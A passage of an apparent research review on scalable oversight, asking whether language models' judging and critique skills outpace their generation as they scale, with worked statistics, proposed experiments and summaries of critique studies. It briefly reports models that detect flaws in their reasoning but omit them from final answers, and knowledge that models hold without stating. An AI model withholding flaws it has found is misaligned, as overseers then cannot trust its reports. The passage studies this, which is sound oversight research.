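*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports a similar distortion in a study of whether AI agents act the same way in different languages. When an agent already behaves inconsistently within one language, switching languages can add little measurable difference, so ranking models by the raw gap between languages largely ranked them by consistency. Dividing each model's gap by its consistency within a language cut the spread between models from 81% to 34%.

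Guessing also distorts the difference, at the low end of the scale. Suppose the judging test in the made-up example consists of true-or-false questions, so that a model guessing at random scores 50. Rescaling the test so that guessing earns 0 and perfect judging earns 100 turns the five judging scores into 16, 32, 48, 64 and 80. Subtracting the generation scores now gives −16, −12, −8, −4 and 0. The gap was positive and shrinking before the rescaling, but now it starts negative and rises to zero, even though the models' answers are the same. Any claim that the gap widens or narrows with scale therefore depends on how the researchers scored the two tests.

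Adding the gap to a regression that already includes generation doesn't help either. The gap is judging minus generation, so the regression is equivalent to one that includes judging and generation.

### Building a capability score

Testing the capability hypothesis requires a number for general capability. Ren and colleagues built theirs from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks. They first rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. The first principal component, the weighted total that varies most across models, then gives each benchmark a weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. A model's capability score is its own weighted total:

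capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where the z's are the model's rescaled scores. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58 and a model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. The component's share of the variation, about 70% for chat models, rose to 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models, which have had no chat training.

These percentages follow almost automatically from the correlations between benchmarks, so on their own they don't show that there is a single underlying ability. Ren and colleagues' benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675. If every pair of 12 benchmarks had that correlation, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variation. For the generation and judging scores of the five made-up models, the first component would capture 100% of the variation and would be t in different units, even though only judging makes the method work.

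Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such a principal component is largely a stand-in for model size, and that researchers should model scale and capability separately. In Kearns's statistical model, size can influence a few capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, with some measurement error. Principal components also mix what the benchmarks share with what is specific to each. Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to keep only the shared part.

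A single capability score also misses some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one score to each model and finds that it predicts benchmark results well. But it cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, called "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and maths. Zhu found that, for 96 model configurations, the average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in scores on tests of professional and agentic work, while three factors predicted 81%. This small improvement was statistically reliable with the best-fitting type of statistical model, but with another type the three factors predicted less well than the average.

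The choice of benchmarks is the bigger problem for separating the two hypotheses. At least eight of Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, in which a model picks the best of several given answers, a task close to judging. A researcher who controls for this capability score is therefore partly controlling for judging, and may find that judging has no separate effect. A fairer score would use only tasks in which the model must write the answer itself.

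### Confounder or mediator?

Even with perfect measurements, the researcher has to decide what scale is doing. There are two simple possibilities:

- Scale → judging, and separately scale → the method works
- Scale → judging → the method works

In the first case scale is a confounder, a third factor that causes both the supposed cause and its supposed effect. Larger models judge better and also happen to be better at whatever makes the method work, so improving judging alone would not make the method work better. In the second case judging is a mediator, the factor through which scale has its effect. Both hypotheses are then partly true, because scale made the method work by improving judging.

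Researchers often "control for scale" as a precaution, which amounts to comparing only models of similar size. If judging ability rises closely with scale, those models judge about equally well, so judging appears to have no effect even if it is a real cause. In the made-up example, two models with the same t have the same judging score, so comparing them can't show whether judging has an effect.

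Controlling for judging skill can also hide the effect of scale. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that when a cause works entirely through one mediator, adjusting for that mediator makes the estimated effect exactly zero. Adjustment can also exaggerate an effect or reverse it. In their simulated example, more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. After adjustment for smoking, the estimate rises to 13 points, because education also reduces smoking and the adjustment removes that benefit. Something similar could happen with safety methods, since scaling up both models improves the judge but may also make the generator's mistakes harder to spot. A researcher who held judging skill constant would see only the second effect and might conclude that scale makes oversight worse.

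*The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, gives a rule for such cases. If A confounds the effect of Z, then Z mediates the effect of A, so the two effects need separate analyses. Here A is scale and Z is judging, so a regression must include scale to estimate the effect of judging, but leave judging out to estimate the total effect of scale. Papers often take both estimates from a single regression that contains both variables, which is a mistake.

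If judging is a mediator, a developer could make a method work with a small model by training it to judge, and a larger model might not help if its judging had not improved. If scale is only a confounder, neither would be true. The developer can't tell which is the case by observing ordinary models as they grow. Telling these cases apart requires changing judging without changing everything else, or finding a comparison in which capability stays the same.

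### Four tests

Four kinds of experiment can do this, and the hypotheses make different predictions about each.

| Test | Asymmetry hypothesis | Capability hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and vary how checkable the task is | The method helps more where answers are easier to check | It helps equally on tasks that are equally hard to solve |
| Pair every judge with every generator | Gains follow how well the judge judges, even if it is the weaker model | Gains follow the models' general capability |
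| Train judging alone | The method works better | It works no better unless general capability also rises |
| Compare methods with and without a model as judge | Only the methods with a judge depend on judging skill | Both kinds improve together as capability rises |

One way is to vary the task while using the same model, which keeps general capability constant. However, it is hard to find tasks that differ only in how easy they are to check. Lu and colleagues compared easily checked tasks such as Sudoku with tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it. But these tasks also differ in subject, format and how much the model was trained on them.

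Asking two questions about the same problem would make a cleaner comparison. For example, a model could name the prime factors of 8,633 or state how many it has. Both require finding 89 and 97. A judge can check "89 and 97" by multiplying, but has to factor 8,633 to check "two". The count is easier to guess, so the experimenter would need to choose problems on which the generator's success rates for the two questions match. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure difficulty, which is to average the success rates of 15 models that each attempt a problem 64 times.

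If the method helps more with the factors than with the count, that is evidence against the capability hypothesis, because the model and the underlying problem are the same in both cases. But this test applies only to the task reading, not to the scale at which a method starts to work.

When one model judges its own answers, its ability to generate and its ability to judge rise together. Pairing every judge with every generator separates the two, because either one can be held fixed while the other changes. Zhou and colleagues did this with 15 judges and 15 generators, and Lu and colleagues with 12 of each.

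The grid can rule out the crude idea that a stronger model in either role always makes the method work better. A more careful capability hypothesis survives, however. Suppose the gain depends on the judge's strength relative to the generator's:

gain = a + b × (judge's capability − generator's capability)

If b is positive, gains rise with stronger judges and fall with stronger generators. Supporters of the asymmetry would expect the same pattern, since stronger generators probably make subtler mistakes, so finding it supports neither side.

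The constant a looks more informative, because it is the gain when judge and generator are equally capable. It should be positive if judging is easier than generating, but it can also be positive when judging is just as hard. Suppose a judge and a generator each solve 60% of problems independently, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time. The judge solves each problem itself and accepts the generator's answer if it matches its own. Both models are right on 36% of problems and agree on a wrong answer in 4%, so 36/40, or 90%, of accepted answers are correct. The gain is 30 points, although judging took as much skill as solving. Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that judges often work this way.

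The experimenter should therefore record how much improvement comes from matching the judge's own answers, and count only the gain beyond that as evidence that judging is easier. The grid should include equally capable models from different families, because Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from generators that resemble them. It should also include judges with the same capability score but different judging skill. If those judges produce equal gains with the same generator, judging skill doesn't help predict the gain once capability is known.

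**Training judging alone** is the most direct way to tell a confounder from a mediator, because it changes judging but not scale. In the made-up example, the model with t = 2 scores 66 on judging and 44 on generation. If further training raised only the judging score, to 80, the method should start to work under the judging rule but not under the other two.

Training rarely affects only one skill, so the experimenter has to retest generation and general capability afterwards. A second copy of the model should get the same amount of training on something unrelated, to check whether any extra training helps. The reverse test would be to train generation alone.

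Lu and colleagues compared models before and after training in reasoning, which is closer to the reverse test. In the Qwen3 family, this training raised average solving accuracy by 35.4% but lowered the gain from having the models filter their own answers. This suggests that solving and useful judging can move in opposite directions, though part of the drop may be a ceiling effect, since a model that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer to filter out. The trained models also often checked their work while solving, so a separate check could add less. The gain from judging other families' answers rose, so the training had not simply made the models worse judges.

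AI feedback, critique assistance and debate use a model as a judge. Asking a model to avoid stereotypes before it answers does not, and neither does training it to imitate good answers written by people. If all of these methods start to work at about the same level of capability, judging is unlikely to explain why they work.

This is the weakest of the four tests, because it relies on the same small and selective set of methods as the historical record, and those methods have different goals. A method without a separate judge may also involve hidden judging, as when a model reconsiders a draft in its reasoning. The comparison is more useful alongside an intervention, such as training a model to judge. If that training improves AI feedback but not the model's response to a simple instruction, general capability is a poor explanation for the difference.

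### A combined study

One study could run all four tests. The researchers would start with six base models of different sizes and families and make two versions of each, one trained to judge and the other trained for just as long on an unrelated skill. These twelve models would be the judges, and twelve other models, also of various sizes and families, would be the generators. Every judge would evaluate answers from every generator, which makes 144 pairs.

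Each pair works through several hundred problems in two forms, one easy to check and one hard to check, with matched success rates. The researchers hold an answer key that the models never see. They record the share of the possible improvement that each judge achieves, then subtract the share that matching the judge's own answers would have achieved. The judge models also answer questions themselves, with and without an instruction to avoid a known error. This provides the method without a judge.

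The analysis could then estimate:

gain = baseline + b₁ × judging training + b₂ × checkable form + b₃ × judge's capability + b₄ × generator's capability + judge effect + generator effect + problem effect + error

The asymmetry hypothesis predicts that b₁ and b₂ are clearly positive. The capability hypothesis predicts that both are near zero, provided the training did not change general capability, and that b₃ and b₄ account for the results. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are all positive, both hypotheses are partly right, and the sizes of the coefficients show how much each contributes. Adding an interaction term between judging training and checkable form would show whether better judging helps mainly where checking is easy.

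The researchers should define "near zero" before they see any results. Zhu, for example, predicted in advance that removing release date would lower the main factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. Without a published threshold, Zhu could easily have called the same result a success.

### Why 144 pairs are not 144 observations

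The 144 pairs share only 12 judges and 12 generators. If one judge is unusually lenient, that affects all 12 pairs in its row, and testing it with more generators doesn't reveal whether other judges are lenient too. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the variance of an average over such a grid. For a full 12 by 12 grid it is

variance = (12σ²_judge + 12σ²_generator + σ²_error) / 144

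where the three σ² terms measure how much gains vary between judges, between generators and for all other reasons. Suppose each equals 1. The variance is then 25/144, or about 0.17. An analyst who treated the pairs as independent would calculate 3/144, or about 0.02, and report a standard error almost three times too small. The grid gives the average gain the precision of about 17 independent observations.

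Even this is optimistic, because it treats the 12 judges as unrelated to one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They made many of the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The effective number of independent votes among k judges with average correlation φ is

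k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives about 2.2 for Kohli's nine. This figure describes votes on the same question, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of judges for the combined study. But it does show that buying models from different companies is no guarantee of independence.

Adding generators without adding judges would soon stop helping. With the same illustrative variances, 12 judges and 1,000 generators would give a variance of about 0.084 from 12,000 pairs, while 24 judges and 24 generators would give about the same variance from 576 pairs. *A lack of robust cross-domain structural priming effects* describes the same limit in psychology, where recruiting more participants eventually stops improving an experiment that uses too few test items.

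Owen proposes resampling whole rows and whole columns, recalculating the result each time and measuring how much it varies. In this example the method would overstate the standard error by about 11%, which is much safer than understating it by two thirds. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends crossed random-effects models, which directly estimate the separate contributions of judges, generators and problems.

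The effect of judging training is easier to measure than it looks from the grid, because each trained judge can be compared with a partner built from the same base model without that training. This comparison cancels out the base model's peculiarities. But the central result then rests on only six comparisons, no matter how many answers the judges read. If the training made no difference, all six would still favour the trained judge by chance about one time in 64.

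## As models grow, do they get better at finding flaws in their own answers?

Saunders and colleagues were the first to measure generation, discrimination and critique on a common scale. They tested all three skills in the same models at several sizes, three years before Lu and colleagues built their grid of judges and generators.

### Five tasks and five models

Most of Saunders and colleagues' results come from topic-based summarisation, in which a model summarises one aspect of a passage, such as its setting. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for about 2,000 stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. No answer key exists for such summaries, so the researchers added four synthetic tasks in which a program can check both answers and critiques. They chose tasks in which checking a critique is easier than checking an answer.

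| Task | What the model produces | What a critique names |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that the values do not satisfy |
| Alphabetising | A list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answers to several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

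Saunders and colleagues trained five models to answer questions, say whether an answer has a flaw, write critiques, rate how helpful a critique is and rewrite answers. The models had earlier learned from different text, so their parameter counts were not comparable. The researchers instead measured scale by loss, which is how badly a model predicts each next piece of text, in this case in human-written examples of the tasks. A lower loss counts as a larger scale.

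This choice makes it harder to separate the two hypotheses. The examples included critiques and verdicts as well as summaries, so the loss partly measures the judging skill that the researchers plotted against it. The loss is also closer to a measure of capability than of size.

### Better critics, harder answers

Each model wrote summaries and then critiqued them, and human labellers decided whether the critiques were helpful. The larger models' summaries had fewer flaws, and their remaining flaws were harder to critique. Labellers found nothing wrong with over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% of the weakest models'. Even so, the larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than the smaller ones did. Results on the synthetic tasks were similar but less consistent.

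OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the results, makes the stronger claim that scale improved critique-writing more than summary-writing. That is hard to establish, because gains in the share of helpful critiques can't be directly compared with gains in the share of flawless summaries. The evidence does show that critics improved fast enough to keep up with the harder answers.

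The largest model's critiques helped people find flaws. Labellers who saw eight critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, they found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques. But the researchers tested assistance only with their best model, so the study doesn't show at what scale critiques start to help.

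### Why did rewriting help only large models?

Saunders and colleagues also asked each model to refine its own summary, either directly or in response to its own critique. A model could keep the original if its discriminator preferred it. Refinement clearly improved the larger models' summaries and did little or nothing for the smaller ones. Without the option of keeping the original, small models did exceptionally badly at refining in response to critiques.

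The critiques account for only part of the larger models' success. Refining an answer with a critique beat refining it without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight refinements without critiques and keeping the best may have worked even better.

This is nearly the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found with harmful responses, where writing a critique first helped only small models. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can often make a response less harmful by deleting something or refusing, but fixing a summary usually requires adding a missing detail correctly.

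*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) pairs critics, which find flaws, with refiners, which fix them, using models of different sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The critic's size had little effect on the final answers. In a sample of critiques, the 32B critic caught more errors than the 0.6B critic, but both gave correct feedback. The 0.6B refiner introduced new errors even when the critique was correct, while the 32B refiner used the critique successfully. Small models in 2022 may also have failed mainly at rewriting their answers.

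### Three skills on one axis

To compare the three skills directly, Saunders and colleagues measured each by the quality of the answers it leads to:

- G (generation) is the average quality of a single answer.
- D (discrimination) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and its own discriminator picks one.
- C (critique) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person rates how valid and serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

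The G-to-D gap, D − G, is a generation-verification gap measured with two samples. The G-to-C gap is C − G, and the C-to-D gap is D − C. A positive C-to-D gap means the model can tell that an answer is bad more reliably than it can explain why.

Suppose a model gets half of its answers right. If it writes two, both are right a quarter of the time, both are wrong a quarter of the time, and in the remaining half exactly one is right. The choice matters only for these mixed pairs. Say the discriminator picks the right answer in 80% of them and the critiques lead to the right answer in 70%. Then

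G = 50%
D = 25% + 50% × 0.8 = 65%
C = 25% + 50% × 0.7 = 60%

The G-to-D gap is 15 points, the G-to-C gap is 10 and the C-to-D gap is 5. A perfect judge would score 75%.

These gaps also depend on how hard the task is. If a model is right with probability p and its discriminator picks the right answer in a fraction a of mixed pairs, the G-to-D gap is 2p(1 − p)(a − ½). With a fixed at 80%, the gap is 15 percentage points when the model is right 50% of the time but only about 5 at 10% or 90%, because mixed pairs become rare. A model that improved from 10% to 50% would therefore show a growing gap even if its judging had not improved.

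This is less of a problem for summaries, since one of two good summaries is usually still a little better. The researchers measured, among other things, how often the selected summary beat an ordinary one from the same model. On that measure, G is 50% for every model, and D and C can reach at most 75%.

### What the gaps looked like

The G-to-D and G-to-C gaps were positive on every task, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. In summarisation, both gaps may have grown slightly with model size.

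In summarisation, the C-to-D gap was positive and roughly constant across the five models, because larger models wrote better critiques and their discrimination improved about as much. The gap was also positive for 3-SAT, but it was negative for addition and RACE, where critiques selected better answers than the discriminator did. The gap may have fallen with scale on most of the synthetic tasks, but it may have risen on RACE.

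A positive gap suggests that the model has knowledge it does not put into words. Saunders and colleagues also raise a more mundane possibility, that a discriminator might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to contain flaws. Its verdict would then often be right even though it had not identified any specific flaw.

### How can a poor critic beat a good discriminator?

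The negative gaps are probably due to the way the study measured critique. In the addition task, no critique of a correct sum can be valid, and the checking program rejects every false one. Suppose the critic finds the wrong digit in only 40% of incorrect sums. In a mixed pair, it identifies the right answer in those 40% of cases. In the other 60%, neither critique is valid, and a random choice is right half the time, which brings the total to 70%, as in the example above. So a critic that misses most errors can still reach a C of 60%, because the program removes its false critiques but does not correct the discriminator's mistakes.

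Saunders and colleagues describe this as a bit of search against the ground truth. They expect the advantage to shrink as models learn to predict which critiques people will accept, and they consider whatever remains a real benefit of involving a person. In summarisation, the discriminator did better even without this advantage. Showing people eight critiques per answer instead of one raised C, but it still seemed to fall short of D.

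Saunders and colleagues also ran a test without a human, which resembled a very short debate. The largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. It did worse when it relied on its own rating of how helpful its best critique was than when it judged the summaries directly, and writing more critiques did not close the gap. They caution that debate might still work with larger models.

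Another weak point is that labellers working alone miss many flaws. They found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries, while labellers with assistance found them in 78%. If people are especially likely to miss the subtle flaws that large models produce, the measured trends could be wrong in either direction.

Saunders and colleagues had "no strong reason" to believe that the improvement in self-critique with scale was a fundamental trend. They trained their models only to imitate human examples, and did not know whether the improvement would continue under reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Today's leading models are trained extensively with reinforcement learning.

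Leike was mostly hopeful in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calling the C-to-D gap surprisingly small and reporting that OpenAI had since struggled to find a clear case of such hidden knowledge, either in toy tasks or in coding problems made for the purpose. But Leike also found it worrying that the gap did not shrink with model size. If a stronger model detects subtler flaws but its critiques still leave some of them out, people will keep missing those flaws.

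### When models rate their own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied discrimination without critique. Its measure of scale was cleaner because it used four Anthropic models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, all trained in the same way. A model answered a question, then saw its own answer and gave the probability that the answer was true. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and predicting the last word of a passage.

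Kadavath and colleagues found that the answers a model rated as more likely true than false were right far more often than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size, so they concluded that verification was improving faster than generation.

Part of that growth could come from larger models getting more answers right, even if they judge answers no better. Suppose a model accepts 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If 10% of its answers are right, 25% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 15 points. If a larger model gets 40% right and judges exactly as well, 67% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 27 points. Most of the other measures of self-evaluation also improved with size, so larger models did judge better. But the widening difference doesn't show that judging improved faster than answering.

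Answers from small models were also easier for their models to classify than answers from large ones, whatever the size of the judge. Saunders and colleagues found the same pattern with critiques. In both studies, larger models were better judges, but their own answers were harder to judge.

### Has critique caught up since 2022?

More recent studies use different measures, so their results can't simply be added to the flat line to extend it to newer models. They still show that models detect more flaws than they explain.

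In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to very hard physics questions. Eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, then looked for errors without seeing the correct answers. On average, they flagged 62% of the flawed solutions but named the first false step in only 26%.

Those two figures exaggerate the gap between discrimination and critique. A model gets credit in the first figure even when it flags a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and the models also flagged about a third of the sound solutions. The second figure is strict because it counts naming a real but later error as a failure. People in a pilot study often disagreed about the exact step. On the 19 flawed solutions where the human annotation, the AI annotation and the final label all picked the same step, the models named it 38% of the time. The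 averages also cannot show whether the gap changes with capability.

Models sometimes identify a flaw while reasoning but leave it out of their answer. *MMPCBench* (2026) gave flawed requests to five models that handle both images and text. On average, their reasoning identified the flaw in 47% of cases and their final answers in 28%. The models differed little in how often their reasoning caught a flaw but a great deal in how often they reported it. The gap between the two rates was 11 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 for GLM-4.6V. Since the models had already described the flaws they left out, they probably lacked a habit of reporting rather than an ability to explain. However, the test covered flaws in the user's request, not in the model's own answer.

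In *MMPCBench*, the missing critiques were visible in the reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to the hidden knowledge that concerned Leike. The researchers inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning and found that the models sometimes reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. The models' internal activity distinguished these cases. Strengthening or weakening the relevant pattern of activity controlled how well the models detected errors.

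Training can also improve critics' feedback while leaving them poor at discrimination, or telling good answers from bad. In *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues found this when they rewarded critics only for feedback that led to better revisions.

So the gap still exists in several forms. We don't know whether it is still flat, because these studies don't measure discrimination and critique together across a range of model sizes.

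### Can weak models judge what they cannot answer?

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports a very large asymmetry between answering questions and critiquing answers. Eight models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly, as judged by the much stronger GPT-5.4. When the same models critiqued answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of their verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. If these figures are right, the ability to judge answers hardly depends on general capability.

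The physics study suggests the opposite. Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on flawed and sound solutions) of 84%, while Qwen3-32B scored 53%, barely better than guessing.

The choice of score may explain much of the conflict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the weaker physics judges, flagged 97% of the flawed solutions and 92% of the sound ones, giving it a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. If 95% of the solutions had been flawed, the same flagging rates would have made about 93% of its verdicts correct. A judge that barely distinguishes flawed from sound solutions can therefore have a high raw agreement rate. The high agreement for GPT-3.5 Turbo would be much stronger evidence with separate rates for right and wrong answers.

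Models also have more trouble finding their own mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that three reasoning models were worse at critiquing their own solutions than other models' solutions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, found that even the strongest critics could be substantially worse at judging their own reasoning. This is probably because the misunderstanding that causes an error also makes the error look right. More capable models have fewer such misunderstandings, but they still have no independent check on the ones that remain.

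### Critiques of critiques

If checking an answer is easier than writing one, checking a critique may be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 32 people and then with models in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. At each stage, participants read two pieces of work from the previous stage and gave their own answer to the original question. A "critique" here therefore includes a new answer, not just a description of a flaw.

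People's accuracy rose at every stage. On school maths questions, it was 66% when they answered alone, 83% when they critiqued two answers, 91% when they critiqued two critiques and 94% one level further up. Some of this gain comes from the extra work behind each final answer. A majority vote among five separate answers, which takes about as much effort as one critique of critiques, was right 82% of the time. On civil service exam questions, critiquing beat such a vote by only about two percentage points, or one or two questions out of 64.

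Models gained much less. In most settings, their critiques, and their critiques of those critiques, brought little or no improvement over their first answers. Wen and colleagues looked more closely at Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B on questions the models usually got wrong. Qwen's accuracy on maths rose from 31.7% to 34.6% after one round of critique and to 35.9% after three.

Given one right and one wrong answer, Qwen ended up with the right one 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance. When both answers were wrong, it found the right one in only 1.1% of cases. Adding levels did not help, because each new critic had the same difficulty telling a good argument from a bad one. The method depends on this ability, which people seem to have had and these models mostly lacked.

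### What the curves mean for the three readings

This evidence best supports the threshold reading. In the 2022 study, small models got better summaries by choosing between two of their own, which requires only judging. Rewriting, which also requires generation, helped only the larger models. The later experiment with separate critics and refiners fits this pattern, since a small critic did nearly as well as a large one but a small refiner spoiled its own revisions. Even if rewriting simply takes more capability than choosing, as a supporter of the capability hypothesis could argue, the skill a method needs would still help determine the scale at which it works. The hypothesis was supposed to predict that scale from capability alone.

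Models don't start judging well at a fixed scale, however. Qwen3-32B could hardly judge difficult physics, although models from 2022 could judge summaries, so any threshold depends on the task. The C-to-D gap suggests that it also depends on the kind of judging. AI feedback needs only a verdict, while critique assistance and debate need valid reasons. If critique keeps trailing discrimination, AI feedback should become viable on a given task before the other two methods.

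The gap reading does less well because the gap did not predict when refinement would work. In summarisation, refinement went from useless to useful as models grew, but small models already had positive G-to-D and G-to-C gaps, and these grew slightly at most. The gap might still predict how much critique assistance helps, but testing that would require assistance experiments with models of several sizes.

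The evidence for the task reading is mixed. The sign of the C-to-D gap changed from task to task within the same models, which a single capability score cannot explain. But the changes did not follow how easy each task is to check in theory. 3-SAT is a textbook example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check, because one unsatisfied clause proves an answer wrong. Yet the models were worse at naming such a clause than at telling that the answer was wrong. On addition, where checking a sum takes about as much work as computing it, critiques did better than verdicts.

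## Does the gap between judging and generating widen with scale?

The summarisation experiments of 2022 gave weak evidence that the gap between judging and generating grows slightly with model size, but they covered only five models. Two later studies measured the gap in many more models and seem to contradict each other. Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap rises with training compute, while Lu and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. The apparent conflict matters because the gap reading uses the size of the gap to predict how much a method will help.

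### Two versions of the gap

Song and colleagues tested 21 base models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Each model answered each problem 128 times and judged every answer once. The gap is again the rise in accuracy from filtering. The relative gap divides that rise by the room for improvement on each question, then averages over the questions:

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

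Suppose a test has two questions. Filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on the easy one and leaves it at 20% on the hard one. The average gap is 2.5 percentage points. The relative gap is 50% on the easy question (5/10) and 0% on the hard one, which averages to 25%. Dividing the average gap by the average error rate before filtering would instead give 2.5/45, or about 6%. The relative gap therefore gives a lot of weight to questions a model already answers correctly most of the time, and larger models have more of those.

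The two versions behave very differently in the Qwen-1.5 family. Each model wrote a short justification and scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
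| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

From 4 billion parameters upwards, the gap hardly changes, but the relative gap more than doubles. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. This amount differs between model families.

Both versions also depend on how the researcher asks for the judgement. When Qwen-1.5 14B labelled its answers "Correct" or "Incorrect", keeping the fifth it was most confident about lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When it compared its answers in pairs, in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose by 3.2 points. The upward trend appeared only with some prompts and, among chat-trained models, in only one of three families.

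Song and colleagues also conclude that the smallest models have no gap. Their figures clearly support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Two other models they put in this group, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained less than one point when they scored answers from 1 to 10, but 3.4 and 2.2 points when the researchers kept the most confident fifth of answers. So there may be a minimum size for useful self-judging, but that size depends on the prompt.

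### Can the relative gap rise without better judging?

Suppose a generator is right a share p of the time, and a judge accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. If every question is equally hard, then

accuracy after filtering = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

relative gap = p(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, filtering raises accuracy to 35.5%, a gap of 5.5 points and a relative gap of 8%. If the generator is right 75% of the time, filtering raises accuracy to 79.4%, a gap of 4.4 points and a relative gap of 18%. The relative gap more than doubles although the judge is no better, and the absolute gap changes little. The Qwen-1.5 family shows roughly this pattern.

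A rising relative gap is therefore weak evidence that larger models judge better. Song and colleagues provide better evidence by pairing different judges and generators from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with the judge's training compute when the generator was fixed, and shrank with the generator's training compute when the judge was fixed. Song and colleagues attribute the shrinking to subtler errors, though a better generator also leaves fewer errors to remove.

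When the same model judges and generates, these two trends work against each other. A larger model is a better judge but is harder to improve as a generator, which would explain why the absolute gap shows no trend.

### The gap gets used up

Song and colleagues also trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, a method close to AI feedback, and then measured the gap again. In four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7B to 72B, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it fell about equally fast at every size.

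The 7B model became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. It had probably settled on wrong answers that it had mistakenly judged correct. This loss didn't occur when the researchers used the answer key as the judge, but it did occur when they used the 72B model, a better but imperfect judge.

A small gap can therefore mean either that the model is a poor judge or that it has already learned most of what it could learn from its own judgments. This complicates comparisons between old and new models, because some developers now train models on their own judgments before release. Song and colleagues, who give Llama 3.1 as an example, used base models to avoid the problem.

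### Why did newer models gain so little?

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks, which covered maths, logic puzzles, commonsense and specialist knowledge. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It differs from Song and colleagues' gap only in that Lu and colleagues pool all the questions before calculating it.

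Pooling easy and hard questions can make a judge look more useful than it is. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. As a judge, it accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. Half of all its answers are right, but 90% of the accepted ones are, so the verifier gain is 40 points, even though the judge has not found a better answer to any question. However, Lu and colleagues checked their measure against real resampling, in which the generator makes up to ten attempts, stopping when the judge accepts one. Pairs of models with a higher verifier gain improved more.

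The newest families in the study, Qwen3 and a group of smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, consist of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, a little from checking answers by other models in their family, and the most from checking other families' answers. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more of their own wrong answers.

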